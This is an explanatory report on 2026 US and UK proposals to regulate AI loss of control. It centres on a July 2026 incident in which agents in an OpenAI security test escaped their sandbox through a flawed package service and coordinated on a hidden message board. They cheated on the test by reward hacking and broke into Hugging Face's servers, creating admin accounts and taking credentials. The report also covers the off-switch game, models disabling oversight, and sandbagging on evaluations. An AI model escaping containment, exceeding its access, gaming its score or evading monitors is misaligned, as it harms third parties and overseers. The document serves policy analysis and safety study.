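# Legal limits on AI systems that could escape human control

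## Background: the July 2026 escape and the basic terms

In 2026 lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed laws to stop companies from building or running artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people cannot control. The danger is usually called loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most of these laws exist only as bills, drafts or announcements. Supporters of the laws point to an event in July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

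### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that measures how well AI models find and use security flaws in software. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet. They got online anyway, searched for the test's answers, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) first attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and to a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

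OpenAI's technical report from the end of August describes problems that began well before July. On May 12 a copy of a model in a training run left a note on a shared internal service, asking for a file it lacked. Other copies found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By May 26 some of the copies had reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed at about that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the message board again, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. Late on July 4 the shared service failed under the traffic. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the models were back on the internet a day later.

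The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face detected it before OpenAI did. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack and that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 20, after an alert on OpenAI's own network, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the models had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. On July 21, OpenAI said publicly that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

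Sources differ on how many AI agents took part. Hugging Face counted actions rather than agents, and logged more than 17,000. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the case for the research group Redwood Research with the testing organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between July 7 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports "thousands" of agents and more than 70,000 messages. Greenblatt's numbers look the most careful because the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI chose the dates the numbers cover.

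The damage was serious but limited. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found no tampering with its published software or the public models and datasets on its site. On July 16 it said it was still checking whether any customer data had leaked. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, and on July 19 agents gained administrator rights over a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

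Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its side by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. OpenAI's response took longer. It halted the ExploitGym runs, and early on July 20 its responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had carried their messages. By July 23 the company had reported that every job using the prototype's model family was shut down. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. Any law that requires a developer to be able to "shut down" a model will have to specify whether that means stopping one run, stopping one version, or taking all the steps OpenAI took.

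### What failed

Several protections failed together, and only some of them were technical. The isolated test environment had one permitted connection, to an internal service that supplied software packages. That service could reach the internet and had flaws that its maker did not know about. OpenAI had also left off the safeguards it applies to customers, because the test was meant to measure the models' full capabilities.

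No one was watching closely enough, either. OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts, but they did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate in hindsight, after leaving the monitors off. Better monitoring also would not have fixed the decisions of May and June, when people saw warning signs and let the work continue.

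The agents had been trained to keep going on hard problems. They kept going on ones that may have had no solution, and turned to cheating. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task as intended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A statute that defined loss of control as requiring hostile intent, or a wish to escape for its own sake, would not cover the main example that legislators have in mind.

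In another case that summer, models went beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, began the evaluation on July 25 and told OpenAI about the case on August 3. The institute had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

### The basic terms

A developer trains a model by feeding a very large amount of text and other material through a network of adjustable numbers and changing the numbers until the outputs improve. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. This makes whatever behavior earned the reward more likely next time, even if it was cheating. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent during one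 of the training runs behind the prototype.

Model weights are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, which is why OpenAI moved the prototype's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. A developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights and the developer cannot recall them. This availability helped Hugging Face in July. The commercial models it first tried would not process its attack logs because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. But because developers do not control downloaded copies, open-weight models are difficult to regulate with any rule that depends on the developer being able to switch a model off.

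An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that let it take actions as well as produce text. Many agents can run at once on one set of weights, which is how two models could account for 1,200 agents. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what their actions can affect. Sandboxes are one part of containment, the technical and organisational barriers that keep a system, its copies and its actions inside a permitted environment. Shutdown capability is the developer's tested ability to slow, suspend or stop a system it runs. In July, OpenAI's containment failed, but the company was able to stop the system once somebody decided to do so.

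OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and wrote that present capabilities have made loss of control possible. One could fairly object that the incident was itself a loss of control, because from July 8 to July 19 nobody was directing, correcting or stopping the agents, since nobody in a position to do so understood what they were doing. A legal definition has to settle whether a company loses control only when it cannot stop a system, or also when it does not know that it should.

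Release means making a model available to people outside the company. Internal use is everything a developer does with a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The prototype escaped during internal use, and its makers never released it. Most of the bills apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The bills usually identify these companies by their revenue or by the computing power they use in training.

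### Four kinds of rule

The proposals differ in how much they leave to the company. Nearly everything in them is one of these:

- A duty to disclose, or transparency duty, obliges a developer to publish or report its safety plans, test results or incidents, without obliging it to reach any particular level of safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a law of this kind.
- A duty to meet a standard obliges the developer to achieve something. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), announced on its introduction in the House on July 23, 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.
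- A duty to get approval bars an activity until a regulator has agreed to it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced by December 4, 2026, as a licensing scheme under which an advanced model needs approval before release.
- A prohibition rules the activity out. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which MeriTalk reports Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on September 3, 2026, would permanently forbid the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks.

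Disclosure is the cheapest of these for companies, and American states have started with it. California has taken this approach. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature also passed a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. At the federal level, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a 2026 bill announced by Whitesides's office, would have a government centre track how far AI systems now develop other AI systems, and would let the centre's evaluators request internal figures from companies.

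On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). The July case gives their argument reasonable support. OpenAI published a great deal about the incident, but only afterwards, and there had already been warnings inside the company that might have prevented it. A duty to report would have helped only if it had covered those early signs and someone outside the company had had the power to act on them. However, writing a good standard also requires detailed knowledge of the systems involved. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and believed that it worked, and a regulator without detailed disclosure would struggle to write a standard that improved on OpenAI's own judgment.

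The stage at which a rule applies matters as much as the type of rule. A requirement to get approval before release would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The SAFE AI Act, which was a discussion draft from three members of the House as of December 4, 2026, would apply earlier. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. This might still not cover the July runs, because they were themselves tests.

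Actual bills mix these kinds of limits. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported on September 29 that Representative Ro Khanna planned a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The same agency would license training and set standards for shutdown controls. The ban would therefore work as an approval requirement, but the agency that would grant approval does not exist yet.

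### How the proposals arrived

Lawmaking on AI systems that could escape human control began before the July incident. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, the first bill to cite the incident, is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The incident gave lawmakers an example and some urgency. Common Dreams tied the Sanders bill to the summer's run of "breakout" events. Press dates for that bill vary. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that it was unveiled on September 23, almost three weeks after the introduction that MeriTalk recorded. Even so, in mid-September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Sanders bill, Senator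 John Kennedy's bill, or a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter asks AI companies to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | A request with no legal force |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement | Never became law |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs California's SB 53 on safety disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
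| October 2025 | A public statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence | A request with no legal force |
| July 23, 2026 | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran present the AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced |
| September 3, 2026 | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar present the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced |
| September 16, 2026 | Date set for Kennedy's kill switch bill | Announced, as of September 15 |
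| September 28, 2026 | Khanna outlines the Human Control Over AI Act | Announced, as of September 29 |
| Early December 2026 | Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act appear | Introduced and discussion draft respectively, as of December 4 |

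## What it means for people to control an AI system

Controlling an AI system involves at least five abilities: to direct it, to observe and understand what it is doing, to correct it, to stop it, and to undo what it has done. People can easily have some of these abilities without the others. In July 2026, OpenAI could have stopped its agents on any day, but nobody there was observing them, so the ability to stop them was useless for almost two weeks.

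Official definitions tend to list only some of the five. The definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, covers directing, constraining and stopping a system. The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers directing, modifying and shutting down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's definition with others. Neither the panel's definition nor the code's mentions observing or undoing. Both include the word "reliably", which arguably brings in observing, since nobody can reliably stop something they have not noticed. Undoing is harder to read into either text. When OpenAI shut its agents down, that did not undo their copying of four private code repositories, and Hugging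 Face had to rebuild its own machines.

It also matters who has each ability. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, the division looks roughly like this:

| Ability | User | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Writes instructions, within the developer's limits | Chooses the training, the standing instructions and the tools | Sets rules for the developer |
| Observe and understand | Sees the output | Can read logs and chains of thought, if it keeps them and someone looks | Sees what the developer discloses and what its own testers find |
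| Correct | Can rephrase a request | Can retrain the model or add filters | Can order a fix where a law allows it |
| Stop | Can end their own session | Can shut down every copy on its servers | Can order a shutdown where a law allows it |
| Undo | Sometimes, with backups | Rarely, once the effects reach other people's systems | Can compel compensation, seldom repair |

Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model has most of the powers in the developer's column. The state's column depends heavily on powers that were still only proposals at the US federal level as of December 4, 2026.

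A system can therefore obey its developer and still be outside public control. Suppose a company's internal agents hide a bad test result from a regulator because the company told them to. The company still has every ability in the developer's column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review from February, reserves the term "loss of control" for systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", so this case would not count. That definition seems sensible, because a company misusing a tool it controls is a familiar legal problem, unlike a tool that escapes. But a law could then prevent every loss of control and still leave the public with no say over what the systems do.

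### Meaningful human control

The most developed theory of what control requires came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats and campaigners had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it in detail. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to provide a detailed account, and argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person whose whole job is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence what happens.

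Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces, for example, may see every reason to run into the street and help an injured person, but be unable to go because the fear determines what they do, whatever the reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to a whole arrangement of people, software and machines, which gives them two necessary conditions for human control.

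The first is tracking, which requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It made no errors on the pictures it received, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record in ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of tracking. The July agents had a similar fault, since their training had rewarded correct answers and sometimes also rewarded cheating.

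The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This can fail even when everyone means well. In the paper's example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. OpenAI's situation before the July attack looks similar, since the people who noticed the early signs were not the leaders responsible for responding to them.

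Tracing also covers what people did or failed to do earlier. A pilot who cannot override a faulty system in mid-air may still be to blame for not checking it before take-off. But the pilot can only check the system if its designers made that possible, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to do so. The same reasoning would support requiring AI developers to keep usable logs, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

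The paper acknowledges a large gap in the theory. Tracking requires the reasons to be human but does not settle whose reasons count. Under the theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack therefore has meaningful human control over it. For self-driving cars, the paper answers that the car should follow the traffic rules society has set through public authority, not one driver's peculiar reading of them. Frontier AI, however, has few such rules to follow.

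AI agents that work for days on one assignment are harder to control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft or brake now, and distal reasons, which are broader and further from the action. A system can follow a person's proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to follow the distal ones. For example, an assistant might clear an inbox exactly as instructed but offend half of its user's clients.

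Tracing is much easier to write into law than tracking. A statute can require a company to name a person who understands a system and is accountable for it. Tracking would need tests that cover situations that have not happened yet, and engineers have been slow to agree on what to measure. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that nobody had yet specified, in general terms, properties that developers can build to put the theory into practice, and it attempts to do so.

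### Sudden and gradual, reversible and irreversible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control scenarios as ones in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Scenarios differ in speed, but the main distinction is between active and passive loss. In an active loss, the AI system's behavior undermines control, for example by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. In a passive loss, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and important social functions that they gradually lose control.

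Passive loss of control will almost certainly be gradual, and there is some early evidence of how it might begin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These are modest effects on single tasks, far from a society that cannot govern itself. But they suggest that people may lose the ability to correct an AI system early on, while they can still switch it off. A hospital whose doctors can no longer read scans without an AI system will be very reluctant to switch it off.

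Active loss of control can also be slow. Two months passed between the first note on OpenAI's internal service and the attack on Hugging Face. A law that treats loss of control as a sudden emergency, with reporting deadlines that start when someone declares an emergency, could fail to cover a case like this until the end.

Experts have changed their wording on reversibility, and perhaps their views. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a recovery at enormous cost would count. The 2026 wording includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". This distinction is useful in practice because an emergency plan can help if recovery is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, only prevention would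 have helped. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) pointed out that an irreversible loss of control does not have to be catastrophic. An escaped copy that nobody can delete would be tolerable if it did little harm.

Stix and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to put all this on a scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sorted the results into three grades:

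- Deviation covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion. They took that figure from an American government threshold for a national-level event and adjusted it for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

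The grades are useful vocabulary, but the chart behind them supports less than it appears to. Its axes are severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both, a proxy they acknowledge is imperfect. So the chart cannot show a disaster that was easy to stop or a minor nuisance that nobody can stop, two cases a legislator would want to treat very differently.

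The July incident fits some of these definitions and not others. It was a loss of control if that means people could not reliably direct, constrain or stop the agents at the time, but not under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control within days and with tolerable losses. It was presumably a Deviation on the Apollo scale. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but warned against taking reassurance from that uncertainty. The February report had judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control and that agents could not yet operate on their own for long, a judgment that looks dated after the July incident.

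### The off-switch game

People can stop a machine only if it does not prevent them from doing so. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to examine what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

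The model has a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how much a possible action is worth to the human. It can take the action at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

For example, suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

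- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

So the robot defers to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad. The robot learns what the human wants from the human's decision and loses nothing by waiting for it.

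Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human now makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, and the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

- Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.
- Deferring yields 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.25 × (−20) = 6.25.

The robot no longer has a reason to defer. It would have one if the human erred less than about 18% of the time, or if the robot were less sure of itself. With the original probabilities, deferring to the same fallible human yields 2.5, which is still better than switching off. Whether the robot has a reason to defer depends on its doubt relative to the human's error rate.

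A flat error rate is cruder than the one in the paper, where the human errs mostly when little is at stake. Under the paper's formula, a human who wrongly blocks the +10 action a quarter of the time would wrongly permit the −20 action only a tenth of the time. Deferring would then yield 6.55, which is still less than 7. For the case where the robot's estimate follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the strength of the incentive to defer, Δ:

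Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures the robot's doubt about that value. E[π′] is the average rate at which the human's chance of permitting the action rises with the action's true value, so it is a rough measure of the human's judgment. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgment, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better by ignoring the human.

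Sometimes a robot should act without the human's approval. In the paper's example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. In the model, the 7 from acting and the 6.25 from deferring both measure benefit to the human, so the human is better off when the robot skips approval, provided its estimate is right. If the robot is overconfident, skipping approval harms the human. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot calculates with 0.9 and 0.1. It acts, and the average result is −2, whereas deferring to the same error-prone human would have given 2.5.

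Designers cannot solve this by making the robot completely uncertain about what people want, because it would then be useless to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in usefulness is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. Later work has mostly refined the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts it as a game in which chance first decides what the action is worth. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an imperfectly rational human signals preferences to the robot, which then chooses what to do.

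The model covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needs, and decide afterwards, as the original paper acknowledges. A more serious problem is that the model assumes the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, which developers do not know how to guarantee. The training OpenAI has described rewarded its agents for achieving a score. That makes them more like the conventional machine that the paper uses as a contrast, which takes its objective for granted and has a reason to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar behavior in laboratory tests, where models disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs".

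Even so, the game's practical lesson for anyone drafting a shutdown rule is that safety depends partly on the competence of the people who can shut the system down. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's responders had received an alert but advised that the test could continue.

### Why no general safety test can exist

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible even in theory. Such a system could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and containing it would require simulating whatever it might do. If they are right, a regulator could not guarantee containment of a superintelligence by checking it before anyone turns it on.

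The argument rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. A perfect safety checker would correctly determine, for every program, whether it will do harm. For any program P, someone could write a second program that runs P inside a sealed simulation, where P can't affect anything outside, and then does something harmful if P finishes. The second program does harm exactly when P finishes, so the checker's result for it would also show whether P finishes. Since this would work for every P, the checker would be a procedure of the kind Turing proved impossible, so it cannot exist.

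The argument is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. A procedure could still work for some programs, or for all of them if it is allowed to sometimes fail to give the right answer. Many individual programs are easy to prove things about. For example, it is easy to prove that a program written to count to ten and then stop will stop.

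A checker can also give a third answer, "not shown". If it approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety, and otherwise answers "not shown", it need never approve a dangerous program, but it will reject some safe ones. A law that puts the burden of proof on the developer works the same way and has the same drawback.

Lawmakers and engineers can also restrict what people build. If a programming language has no way to write an endless loop, every program in it finishes, so nobody needs a checker to determine whether a program will finish. A hard limit on running time has the same effect. Similarly, an aircraft regulator can insist on designs that engineers know how to analyze, so it does not need a method for judging every object that might fly.

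The obstacles to proving today's AI models safe are more ordinary but still severe. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to use in a proof, and nobody understands in enough detail how the billions of numbers in a large model produce its behavior. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026) reports the UN panel's warning that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. Research could change that, but it cannot produce the procedure that Turing proved impossible. A legislator who hears that safety is "mathematically impossible" to prove can ask which problem the speaker means.

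For now, it is more realistic to prove things about the container an AI model runs in than about the model itself. A computer with no outside connection cannot send data over a network, however capable its software is. But such a proof covers only the parts of the system that someone included in it. A proof that OpenAI's agents could reach nothing except the internal package service would have been correct, but the agents would still have got out through flaws in that service.

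## How draft laws define loss of control

No procedure can sort every possible AI system into safe and unsafe, so drafters have to choose a narrower test that an inspector or a court can apply. Existing texts rely on four kinds of evidence: the harm a system has done, how it has behaved, what it can do, and whether people can still intervene. The kind of evidence a law uses largely determines whether it applies before, during or only after an accident.

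### Harm already done

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Most of the definition covers only incidents in which someone is injured or killed. Loss of control over a frontier model qualifies if it causes "death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to unauthorised access to model weights. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model evaded its developer's control.

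The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 and still a bill as of December 4, defines one kind of "covered incident" as conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. By comparison, the mildest of Stix and colleagues' three grades of loss of control has an upper limit of about $1.4 billion.

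The main advantage of a test based on harm is that outsiders can count the harm without the developer's help, since hospitals and insurers keep their own records. Proving what caused the harm is more difficult. Hugging Face, for example, could not by itself identify the model that had attacked it.

Harm-based definitions apply only after the harm has occurred, and if a loss of control is severe enough, nobody may be left in a position to enforce the law. They also exclude near misses, such as the July 2026 escape, which injured nobody. They can also be too broad. If an ordinary bug in a dispatch service built on a frontier model sent ambulances to the wrong addresses and ten patients died, that would be a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, even though the engineers could switch the service off in a minute.

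### How the system behaved

The rest of the Kill Switch Act's definition concerns behavior. Covered incidents also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples of such a scenario: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

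The word "including" introduces these examples, so an unintended goal meets the definition without any of them. A chatbot that flatters its users because its training rewarded their approval has a goal its developer did not intend. On a literal reading, this is a loss-of-control scenario, and the developer would have 15 days to report it.

The definition could fail to cover a much more serious case. The July agents were trying to get correct answers on a test, the task OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company intended the goal and objected only to the method. The better reading is probably that breaking into another company had become a goal of its own, but it would be unfortunate if the law's main example depended on how finely a judge separates goals from methods. Adding prohibited methods to the definition would solve this.

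SB 53 has one clause about behavior. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The risk condition would exclude a chatbot that merely flatters users. However, the first person to decide whether the risk has materially increased will almost always work for the developer.

That is a general problem with behavioral tests, because developers hold the logs. Developers may also not be looking, as when OpenAI did not run its monitors on the July tests. A rule about concealment has the further weakness that it applies only when the concealment fails, since a model that hides its actions well never produces an incident.

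False alarms are the opposite error. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000. Staff would have to clear 100 false alarms a day to find any real ones. The developer would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, especially if its legal duty starts only when it "becomes aware" of an incident.

### What the system could do

Capability tests can apply before anything has gone wrong. The campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the United Kingdom, has the most unusual one. It defines an artificial superintelligence system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can "circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police), or can neutralise or displace them. The bill was still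 a proposal when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on the British and American bans on September 8.

This definition depends on whether a system could defeat the authorities, and it mentions neither intelligence nor the developer's control. It therefore covers a system that obeys its developer perfectly but could defeat the police, while excluding one that has escaped its developer but could not threaten the state. The definition at least addresses an obedient system in the hands of a company nobody else can restrain, which most definitions of loss of control ignore. It also depends on how strong the authorities are, so the same model could cease to be a superintelligence after the police improved their computer security.

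Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, so the draft adds measurable precursors. Ministers would have to list four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The system must have the skill independently, that is, without meaningful human direction or control over the main steps. The draft also treats automated AI research as a "precursor accelerant", an objective that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible.

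The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493. Press reports give two dates, and September 23 is the better one for the bill because Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered it that day, while the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* still described it as forthcoming on September 3. The bill had not become law as of December 4.

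Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to that point. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) paraphrased the first as a system that "exceeds" human ability. Omitting "match" matters because the best models already on sale can fairly be described as matching people across "a broad range" of tasks.

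S. 5493 also bans any system that displays one of six "precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill generally defines these characteristics as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, introduced in 2025, defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill's testing program would assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to circumvent human control. "Most domains" is a stricter requirement than "a broad range", and the autonomy and self-modification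 conditions narrow the definition further. The program would also study the likelihood of incidents that include loss-of-control scenarios and scheming. The Senate had not debated the bill on the floor when Legisletter summarised it.

Independent evaluators can measure a model's capabilities if the developer gives them access, but they only measure the performance they manage to bring out. A capability test can pass a dangerous model because the testers used poor tools, because safety filters blocked the model, or because it underperformed on purpose. A test can also flag a useful model, because one that finds security flaws for defenders has most of the skills of one that exploits them. No definition based on capability alone can separate the two.

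### Whether people can still intervene

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the everyday meaning of loss of control. It defines loss-of-control risk as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess this risk in advance, so the definition does not depend on an incident having occurred.

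A developer can measure its ability to intervene by holding a drill in front of an inspector. Someone gives the order to stop, and those present observe how long it takes and whether any copy keeps running. This is easier than estimating what a model might do, and the result is clearer. But a successful drill with a cooperative model is weak evidence that the developer could stop one that resists. A drill also doesn't test whether anyone would give the order when it is needed, which was the failure that mattered in July, when OpenAI would probably have passed a drill.

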